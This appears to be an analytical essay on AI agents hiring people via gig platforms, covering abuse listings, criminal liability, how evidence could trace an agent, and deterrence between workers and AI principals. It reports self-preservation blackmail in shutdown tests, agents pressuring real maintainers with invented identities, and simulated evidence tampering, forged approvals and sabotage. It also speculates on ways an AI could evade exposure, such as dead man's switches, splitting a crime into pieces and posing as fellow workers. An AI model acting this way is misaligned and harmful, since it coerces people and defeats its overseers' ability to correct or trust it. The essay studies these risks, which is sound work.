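Most of the jobs are small and some are odd. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing that paid €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did it without learning what it was for. In Budapest, an artist named Peter Weiler, who wanted to try out the site, paid a person $70 to hold up a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

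### What 303 listings showed

Mehta and Deshkumar first worked out how each listing had reached the site. RentAHuman's servers give every poster an identifier whose prefix depends on how he connected, so he can't choose it himself. By this measure, 204 listings came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The 99 listings from the two programmatic channels, about a third of the total, came from 28 accounts.

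The two researchers then read all 303 listings separately and marked the ones that raised a security concern. They disagreed on 24, discussed those, and counted a listing as harmless if they still couldn't agree. They sorted the suspect listings into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Create Gmail and Google Voice accounts for $12 to $15 |
| Impersonation | 4 | Pose as someone else in job interviews for $60 an hour |
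| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Photograph a glacier with GPS data attached for $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1, with places for 500 people |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes for $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Register on cryptocurrency exchanges through referral links |

The classes add up to 35 listings, but elsewhere the paper gives a total of 51 abusive listings without explaining the difference. Abuse therefore made up between 12% and 17% of the listings, less than the roughly 30% that earlier studies cited by Mehta and Deshkumar found on Freelancer.com, where people hire people.

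Some of the labels also seem harsh. One listing that both researchers marked as a security concern asked someone to bring a cold drink to a man outside a venue in Barcelona at 19:30. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the listing, in which an agent explains that "my human David" would be waiting for a Pepsi.

The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the researchers' agreement on which listings were a concern, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure can't be right if they disagreed on 24 of 303 listings, because kappa could then be at most about 0.84. With one listing in six marked as a concern, it would be about 0.72. That is still reasonable agreement, but the counts for single classes are rough.

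The data can't show how many of the 99 programmatic listings an AI wrote, because a person can also use an API key or approve each step an agent takes through MCP. Some of the 204 website listings may also have been automatic, since software can operate a web browser. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for other signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, and others reused nearly identical titles. One automated operation told workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to 127.0.0.1, an address that every computer uses to refer to itself, so the answer would have gone nowhere. This is good evidence that software posted the listings, but a simple script with a few templates would leave the same traces as an AI agent.

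The workers couldn't tell who was hiring them either. The site's poster-type label was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones. By the end of May some accounts had other labels. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from that time, nearly all on RentAHuman, and found 72 with an agent or bot label, from only 20 display names. Users or the platform supply these labels, and outsiders can't check them. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents, so the usual boss on RentAHuman is probably still a person with an AI tool.

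### Who is guilty when an agent hires people for a crime

Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks whom a court could convict if an AI agent used hired people to commit a crime. He writes mainly about English law, which requires both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind for most serious crimes.

The easiest case is a user who deliberately gets an agent to plan a bank robbery, perhaps by tricking the model into ignoring its safety rules. He is guilty even if the people the agent hired carried out the whole robbery. If the agent then commits a bigger crime of the same kind, he may be guilty of that too, provided he foresaw that it might.

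Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent exceeds its instructions. In Krook's example, a user types "make me lots of money" and later discovers that the agent has set up a pyramid scheme, with hired people registering the company and holding the meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the agent is not a legal person. Krook concludes that nobody is liable unless the hired people knew what they were doing. That probably goes too far, because someone who gave a human employee the same order and ignored obvious warning signs could face a civil claim, and for some offences recklessness or negligence is enough for a conviction. Krook also considers negligence, but expects that it would often fail because users can't easily foresee what an agent will do.

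In his last scenario, one agent instructs others, and each hires its own people, who know nothing about the rest. A user who built this system to commit a crime would be guilty, but one who started it innocently may not have known what the later agents would do. If the agents run on models from different companies, each developer can also say that it could not have predicted how they would behave together.

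Krook adds two more scenarios, an unidentified user and a group of users, which brings the total to 20 combinations of person or system and situation. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* summarises the results as one clear case of guilt, ten that depend on someone's state of mind and nine with no liability. But five of those nine concern the AI agent itself, which no court could convict, so the gap in the law is smaller than it appears.

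The hired person's guilt depends on what he knew. English law calls someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime an innocent agent, and treats the planner as if he had committed the crime himself. In an old case that Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder.

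An AI agent could use people in the same way by splitting a crime into errands that look harmless. JURIST describes a client who wants to track someone's movements. One worker confirms when a person leaves a building each morning, another photographs an address in the afternoon, and a third notes which car is parked outside a house at night. None of them knows that he is helping to follow someone. A worker who suspects it and avoids asking may lose the legal protection of not knowing, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

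An innocent agent doesn't know he is taking part in a crime, so he has no reason to keep an insurance file. If he happens to have kept his messages, their main use is to show the police what he was told, whereas the same messages may prove the guilt of an accomplice who knew about the crime. An innocent worker may need them badly because, as Krook points out, if the user can't be found, the worker may be the only identifiable human in the case, and the police would have a strong incentive to find a way of blaming him.

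### What a hired person could keep

| Record | Who has it | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listing and messages | Worker and platform | The exact instruction and when it came | Anyone can edit a screenshot |
| The poster's identifier | Platform, and any worker who copies it | That several jobs came from one account | It names an account, not a person |
| Payment record | Worker's bank or wallet, and payment company | That someone paid for the job | It may name only the platform |
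| Web address for results | Worker | Where the information went | It may stop working within days |
| Login records | Platform | Which connections used the account | The worker can't see them |
| The agent's instructions and replies | Company running the model, or the user | What the user asked for | The worker can't see them, and someone may delete them |

The worker can't get most of the records that would identify the user. Even if he saves everything he can see, he may still need the platform's help or a court order to learn who hired him.

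He may not have a payment record either. According to RentAHuman's home page, the site holds the client's money until the client reviews proof of the work and releases it. But Mehta and Deshkumar found that 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no worker hired. One of the researchers tested a listing by following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot with the application. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

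The client, meanwhile, can collect a lot about the worker. In YeckehZaare's sample, 30.9% of listings required something that identified the worker, 37.1% required a photograph and 26.6% a video. These figures cover what listings requested, not what people sent, so they don't show how much the clients received. Still, an AI principal that hired someone for an illegal errand could get his name, his face and proof that he did it just by checking his work, while he might have only a few lines of text from an account called "User".

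### From the message to the account

To link an instruction to an AI, an investigator would first have to show that it came from a particular account. RentAHuman should have the original message, but the company might have deleted it or refuse to release it. The worker's copy is weak evidence because text is easy to fake and deny.

A notarised web transcript can help a worker prove what a website showed him. On an ordinary encrypted connection, his browser can tell that a page came from the site, but he can't prove this to anyone else, because he and the site share the same secret keys and he could have used them to forge the page. With a notarised transcript, a third party takes part in the connection and holds a share of the keys, so the worker can't forge anything by himself. The third party signs a record of the page without being able to read it. The worker doesn't need the site's permission,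 and he can later reveal only the parts he chooses.

The best-known open system for this is TLSNotary. In 2025 its developers still labelled their releases alpha, meaning early test versions. A worker would have to use it while the message was still online, and a court would have to trust that he and the third party weren't working together. Even then, the transcript would prove only what the site displayed, not who was using the account.

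### From the account to the user

Soon after RentAHuman's launch, a security flaw let people impersonate other users, according to ForkLog's *AI Agents Can Now Hire Humans via New Platform*. Anyone accused over a listing from that period could blame an impostor. Names on the site don't reliably show who is behind an account either, since one MCP account used "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" in turn.

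Payment is probably the best link between an account and a person. According to the JURIST commentary, the site's payment page used ordinary cards and bank transfers in 2026. Banks have to know who their customers are, so a card payment usually leads to a name, though the name may belong to a shell company or to someone whose card was stolen. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't come with a name, and Krook discusses agents that control their own wallets. Even if investigators did everything right, they might be unable to trace a payment from such an agent beyond its wallet.

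The agent might identify its user in a message, as the one in Barcelona did with "my human David". Krook imagines an agent telling a worker that it had decided to do something other than what its user asked. He suggests that if the user is unknown, the message could be the only evidence of who was responsible. It would be a useful lead but poor proof, because models sometimes make false statements, and a guilty user could instruct an agent to send that message to the people it hired.

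### From the user to the model

If the user admits the account is his but says that the agent acted alone, prosecutors need to see what he asked it to do. The company that runs the model may have a log of his requests. Krook cites *New York Times v. Microsoft* to support the claim that courts can order companies to preserve the chat logs of users under investigation. That reads the case too broadly, because it is a civil copyright dispute. In 2025 a judge in the case ordered OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to keep records that it would otherwise have deleted, and the general duty to keep doing so ended that September. OpenAI's usual policy was to remove deleted chats within 30 days.

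A worker's saved message could be very useful because it gives investigators an exact phrase and time to search for in the AI system's logs. If the worker waits a year to hand it over, the matching log may be gone, and there may never have been one if the user ran a freely available model on his own computer. A display name such as "Claude" doesn't identify the model, since any user can type it in.

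Watermarks could identify a model from the text alone. In one simple scheme, before the model chooses each word, software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary randomly into two halves, then nudges the model towards one of them. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half. That share is about 50% in ordinary text and might be 75% in marked text.

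| Length of text | Favoured words expected in marked text | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 30 | 1 in 900 |
| 200 words | 150 | Less than 1 in a trillion |

Instructions for an errand are often closer to 40 words than 200. If the police tested 9,000 unmarked 40-word messages, about ten would wrongly appear marked. Workers hired by the same account could get a much clearer result by combining their messages, but they would have to find each other first.

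Google watermarks text from its Gemini models, using a method it published in 2024, and in 2025 it began offering a detection tool to a limited group of testers. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but had not released it. A user can avoid a watermark by having another model reword the message, or by running an unwatermarked model himself. A positive result would normally show only which company's model wrote the text, because every user's text carries the same mark.

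### From the model to the developer

Investigators who identify the model also learn who developed it, but convicting the developer is much harder. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that under American law, prosecutors generally have to show that a company meant to help criminals, not just that it knew they used its product. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to hide what the ads were selling, and several of its executives were convicted. FedEx treated illegal online pharmacies like its other customers. The US government charged it with shipping their drugs, but dropped the case four days into the trial.

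A worker's records would rarely show whether a developer knew that its model might hire people for crimes and ignored the danger. That evidence would be in the developer's test results and internal emails.

Just Security also describes a self-driving car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service. The case suggests that when software causes harm, the person closest to the event is the easiest to prosecute, although this driver was accused of real fault, unlike an innocent agent.

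### Recruits on Telegram

The closest human parallel is the recruitment of strangers over the messaging app Telegram for sabotage in Europe. In March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held equipment bound for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack, took instructions from a Telegram account called Privet Bot. British prosecutors used messages from the men's phones as evidence and linked the account to Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. Earl pleaded guilty and was sentenced in October 2025 to 17 years in prison. Men he had recruited also went to prison, but nobody who ran the Privet Bot account stood trial.

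So the chats identified the organisation that prosecutors held responsible, but in court they were used only against recruits. Similarly, after an arson attack on an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024, Lithuanian prosecutors blamed Russian military intelligence, but a court jailed a Ukrainian teenager in November 2025. Investigators may have learned more than these public cases show, since intelligence agencies have reasons to keep quiet about handlers they have identified.

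Telegram also lets either person in a private chat delete it for both, so a recruit who hasn't made a copy can lose his evidence whenever the handler chooses.

The Leyton messages helped police work upwards from the men who started the fire to Earl, who had hired them and was in Britain. If an AI agent's user lived in the same country as the worker and paid by card, police could probably reach that user about as easily as they reached Earl. A user abroad who paid in cryptocurrency would be harder to reach, more like the people behind Privet Bot. If the agent was acting for itself, there might be nobody above the worker to arrest.

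## Whether such records would cancel an AI's leverage

If someone hired through a site like RentAHuman did something illegal for an AI principal, the AI could threaten to publish the proof of work he sent in or give it to the police. Whether his own records would deter the AI depends on what it would lose if they came out, and on whether AI systems use compromising information against people at all.

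### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence comes from tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its paper *Agentic Misalignment* describes a fictional firm, Summit Bridge, in which a model played Alex, an agent that read all the company's email and could send messages without approval. Alex read in the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would shut it down at five that afternoon and replace it with another system. The emails also showed that he was having an affair, but nobody told the model to blackmail him.

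Anthropic ran the test 100 times with each of 16 models. In the main version, the model was also told to promote American interests, a goal the company in the test was abandoning. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
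| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the model blackmailed Johnson. No model did so when it faced neither replacement nor a conflicting goal.

In one message, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to Johnson's wife and superiors, then wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Like the keeper of an insurance file, the model was a subordinate threatening to disclose a superior's secret if he harmed it. But it had no part in the secret, so it could reveal the affair without incriminating itself. Some models disclosed the affair without trying to bargain. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to Johnson's wife, posing as an automated security system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. An insurance file doesn't help against an AI that discloses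 without warning, because the target never gets the chance to mention the file.

Anthropic deliberately made the setting artificial. It wrote the emails to suggest that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. It also kept adjusting the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic emphasized it had limited the models' choices. The percentages therefore measure what models do when they have few options, and are weak evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would threaten anyone.

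A model might also blackmail Johnson only because it thinks the scenario is fictional. To check this, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it said it was in a test 64.8% of the time, and it blackmailed Johnson in 6.5% of those runs. It said it was in a real deployment 21.4% of the time, and it blackmailed him in 55.1% of those. This counts against play-acting as the explanation, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

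According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on this test. In one experiment, training on close copies of the scenario reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the figure fell to 3% when the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for refusing.

A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may recognise the test. In an experiment mentioned in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The training appears to have made blackmail rare in these models without removing it, and this evidence does not show how models from other companies behave.

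Models will also look for secrets on a user's behalf. In one simulation, a board member asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to help her win a colleague's vote. It found a confidential personnel note about the colleague's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate and told her she had "immense leverage". It then drafted a threatening message that would look innocent to anyone but the colleague, and described it as "entirely deniable". The colleague could have kept it as a record, but it would have proved very little.

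### Pressure on real people

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published an essay of about 1,100 words attacking his character. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February. The agent had no secret to use, and its essay contained obvious factual errors, so this was public shaming rather than blackmail. The agent later posted an apology but left the essay online.

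The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and denied ordering the essay. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as an AI. The operator's account cannot be verified, and the operator had an interest in blaming the agent.

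The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a more elaborate case that August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

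AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI can't say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. Even so, no one had told it to deceive anyone.

None of these cases involved a person an AI had hired. They make it plausible that an AI principal would put pressure on such a person, but they don't show how often this would happen.

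### What exposure costs an AI

No court can jail an AI, but the people running it can shut it down, retrain it or take away its access. In the deterrence model, L is the principal's loss if the file comes out, and it deters only a principal who acts to avoid that loss. The second column of the blackmail results suggests that models differ in which losses they act to avoid. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs just to avoid a replacement with the same priorities. GPT-4.1 never did, but it blackmailed him in 80% of runs when the replacement also threatened its assigned goal. For some models, then, the loss seems to come from failing at a task, and a hired person would need to know the AI's goal to judge whether his file threatened it.

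An AI that expects to be shut down anyway has little to lose. In Anthropic's demonstration with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model noted that blackmail would leave evidence but still sent the threat, seven minutes before its shutdown.

Exposure can even help an AI achieve its goal. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project it objected to, and the project leader caught it. The model decided to confess because it reasoned that a large investigation into a rogue agent would stop the project. A file proving its misconduct would not have threatened it then.

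Exposure has consequences. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic changed its safety training after finding behaviour such as blackmail in its Claude 4 models.

Stopping a run sets back a particular AI only if it had plans that depended on continuing, and new training changes only the models that go through it. AISI and Anthropic made these discoveries through their own monitoring and tests, respectively, so the discoveries are weak evidence of what would happen if a hired person came forward with a file.

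### Three AI principals

Three kinds of AI principal could have a hold over someone they hired: one hidden inside a company that trusts it, one that is already known but outside anyone's control, and one acting for a human user. As before, harming the worker isn't worth it for the principal if (q − r) × L is greater than G. In this section, q and r count only releases that lead investigators to the principal, and the figures are again invented.

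| AI principal | L | q | r | Extra loss from harm | Does harm pay (G = 20)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in a company, and the file goes to outside investigators | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | No |
| Hidden in a company, and the file goes to an inbox the AI reads | 100 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 5 | Yes |
| Already known and outside anyone's control | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | Yes |
| Working for a user who paid by card | 100 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 60 | No |
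| Working for a user abroad who paid in cryptocurrency | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | Yes |

The hidden AI has the most to lose, because it can act only through access that the company would withdraw once it became suspicious. A hired person whose records point to the company could therefore do the AI a lot of damage. But if he complains to the company, the AI may read the complaint first, as Alex could have done at Summit Bridge. Something similar happened in a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, in which an agent worked on the laptop of a founder who was hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. When the company's lawyer threatened to call in outside counsel, Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the agent, replied from the founder's account and asked her to wait.

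The AI may also be able to change the company's copy of the evidence. In the same simulation, the founder asked the agent to clean up the records of the payment. DeepSeek V4 altered records that could serve as evidence in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce failures, so the counts aren't a fair ranking of the models. If a worker's screenshots contradict the company's altered records, he may look like the forger. He is much better off giving a notarised copy to someone outside the company before he tells the AI about the screenshots.

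A file would do least to deter an AI that everyone already knows about and no one can switch off, which is still a hypothetical case. Evidence of one more crime adds little if the authorities are already trying and failing to stop the AI. The file might contain something new, such as a wallet address or the location of a server, but the AI could move its money or itself within days. The worker would do better to hand over the information at once than to threaten to release it later.

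The agent MJ Rathbun is a partial parallel. It kept running for six days after its attack on Shambaugh, despite wide publicity, because the only person who could stop it was anonymous and chose not to. It became inactive on GitHub, where it had submitted its code, only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

When an agent works for a user, the user is the one who could go to prison, as in the human cases. But he may not be the one deciding whether to harm the worker. Rathbun's operator sent the agent replies of five to ten words and told it to answer people without asking first. A user like that might never hear that a worker had a file, and his agent might carry out a threat that he would have called off. If the worker can reach the user directly, through a payment or an email address, he has good reason to send the warning that way.

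The user also has to worry about the agent itself. In the simulation with the dishonest founder, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models sometimes wrote to warn the investors or the lawyer without permission. The company that runs the model may have logs too. These other possible leaks make the worker less safe, because harming the worker adds to the user's loss only if the secret would otherwise have stayed hidden. If the chance of it coming out some other way is s, the expected extra loss is multiplied by 1 − s. For the user who paid by card, that loss falls from 60 to below the gain of 20 once s passes two-thirds.

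### What favours the hired person

A worker who didn't know he was helping with a crime is usually legally innocent, so he can take his messages to the police. The AI has little to threaten him with, since the errand incriminates it more than him. But his file is a poor deterrent because he has no strong reason to keep quiet, so r is already high in the model. His records are more likely to expose the AI than to create mutual deterrence.

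An AI that wanted a hold over a man who had unknowingly helped it commit a crime would have to change what he knows. It could tell him what his errand had been for, then offer him money to keep quiet or do a second job. If he went to the police at that point, he would still have been innocent when he did the errand. If he took the money and hid what he knew, he would be helping to cover up a crime, and the AI could use that against him. His records would help him most in the hours before he answers the offer.

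Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired people where the risks are common knowledge, so that someone is responsible for crimes an AI arranges. Courts could then convict them without proof of a guilty mind. This might make people more careful about the jobs they accept, but a worker who had done nothing knowingly wrong could incriminate himself by reporting the AI, which would strengthen the AI's hold over him.

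A guilty worker can hope for leniency, as Theuma did, but he usually needs to give evidence against someone more important. If the AI was acting for itself, there may be no one above the worker to convict, and his testimony would be valuable because it could help stop the AI. A state that cared enough about stopping it could still promise immunity to anyone who reports an AI they work for. As in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model of bribery, a large enough reward would make people riskier to hire.

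An AI without a body also needs people to carry out violence, and each person it hires becomes a witness with his own messages. Suppose hiring an attacker adds a 20% chance of exposure and L is 100. The added expected loss is 20, which cancels the gain of 20 from silencing the first worker. Chen could rely on gang members he knew, while an AI recruiting strangers online would have much less reason to trust them.

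An agent can do other kinds of harm without helpers. With little effort, it can publish a man's secrets, write to his employer or send the police an edited version of events. The hired person's best protection is that an accusation about their shared crime would bring investigators to him, and he would then have a strong reason to show them his records. This doesn't protect him if the AI has found something unrelated to the crime, such as an affair in his email. Johnson's affair had nothing to do with Alex, so investigating it would not have produced evidence against the model. A worker who gives an agent access to his accounts therefore takes a bigger risk than one who sends it a photograph of a building.

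### What favours the AI

Theuma had to hide a dictaphone in a sock. An AI agent that works through text can automatically keep every message, identity document and photograph, and make any number of copies, so it could hold a file on each person it had hired.

An AI's files on its workers also record its own conduct. Like Bárcenas's ledgers, they could end up helping investigators, because anyone who seized the server could use them to connect all the AI's workers and errands. The AI could delete its own instructions and keep only the workers' photographs, but it would then be harder to show that a photograph had anything to do with a crime.

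Switching the AI off might not end the threat. During the AISI exercise, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the accounts and used them. An AI principal could similarly set up a dead man's switch by leaving material for another agent or a timed program to publish. A worker who reported the AI might then have his secrets published even after the police had shut it down.

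An AI can also limit what each person learns. Krook compares such an AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan, while the others get only the instructions they need. One worker's record of a harmless-looking errand is then dangerous to the AI only if someone combines it with the other workers' records.

Workers who try to compare notes may have trouble finding each other, because an AI can pose as people who don't exist. The agent in the AISI exercise made up several identities to pressure a single maintainer. A worker looking online for others with the same employer could end up confiding in the AI he works for, and a stranger who offers to keep a copy of his file could also be that AI.

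An AI may ask its helpers to destroy the evidence. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI company in which an agent believed that its employer was publishing a misleading safety result. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent internal data to a journalist, then told a junior employee to delete their conversation and not to admit being involved. The model was trying to expose wrongdoing, but an AI hiding a crime would have the same reason to give that advice.

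Even if a record survives, the AI or its user can dispute it, and an AI can quickly produce documents to support their version. In another of these simulations, Gemini deployed security changes without authorisation, forged a supervisor's name as the approver and tried to create an approval trail afterwards. A hired person could face a forged conversation in which he proposed the crime. Investigators could settle the matter if they had the platform's original messages, but a worker's own screenshots probably would not be enough.

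### One worker and many

A human boss usually has a handful of accomplices, but an AI boss could hire hundreds of strangers. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reporting the AI, independently of the others.

| People hired | At least one reports | At least three report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% |
| 300 | 95% | 58% |

If one report is enough to expose the AI, it is unlikely to stay hidden after a few hundred jobs. If it splits the crime so that investigators need three pieces to understand it, the risk of exposure with 100 workers falls from 63% to 8%. A secret-sharing scheme works the same way, except that here the principal benefits from the missing pieces.

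The 1% is a guess, and workers might not report independently of each other. A news story about one worker could lead dozens of others to recognise the account that hired them and come forward in the same week. But three reports to police forces in three countries might never be linked. The hiring platform is best placed to link them because it can see every listing from an account, but this won't help if the AI uses a new account for each job.

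The risk from other workers also weakens each worker's own protection, for the same reason as with the user's logs. For example, a file that would add 80 to the AI's loss from harming its keeper stops deterring the AI once there are about 140 other workers, any of whom might expose it first. With that many people who could talk, silencing one hardly changes the AI's chance of exposure, so his file gives it little reason to spare him.

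### Whether the workers would report it

*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, a preprint by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to this question. In it, 600 principals told either a human or an AI agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting dice rolls, and false reports could cost a charity money. Delegating to an AI caused more harm than delegating to a person. Observers could then give up some of their own money to flag a principal's instruction and cancel the principal's gain. The preprint concludes that such whistleblowers can contain the harm that delegating to AI does to others.

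That is encouraging, but those observers had taken no money from the principal and had nothing to hide, and the principals were people rather than AIs. A man paid for an errand would lose the income if he reported it, and might have to explain himself to the police. He may also not realise there is anything to report, especially if the job was small and odd, as many on RentAHuman are.

We have to infer most of what an AI's hired worker would do from the accomplices of human bosses, and those accomplices rarely came forward until they were in trouble. Theuma opened his tub of evidence after the police stopped him, and Chen tried to get his confession to the FBI once he was in custody. Prosecutors in the Leyton arson case got the men's messages because police took their phones. Hired strangers would have less loyalty to an AI than Chen's men had to their gang, and less fear of its friends,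 so they might talk sooner. But if they behave as these men did, their records would come out only after an errand had caused enough harm for the police to investigate and left enough of a trail to lead them to a worker.
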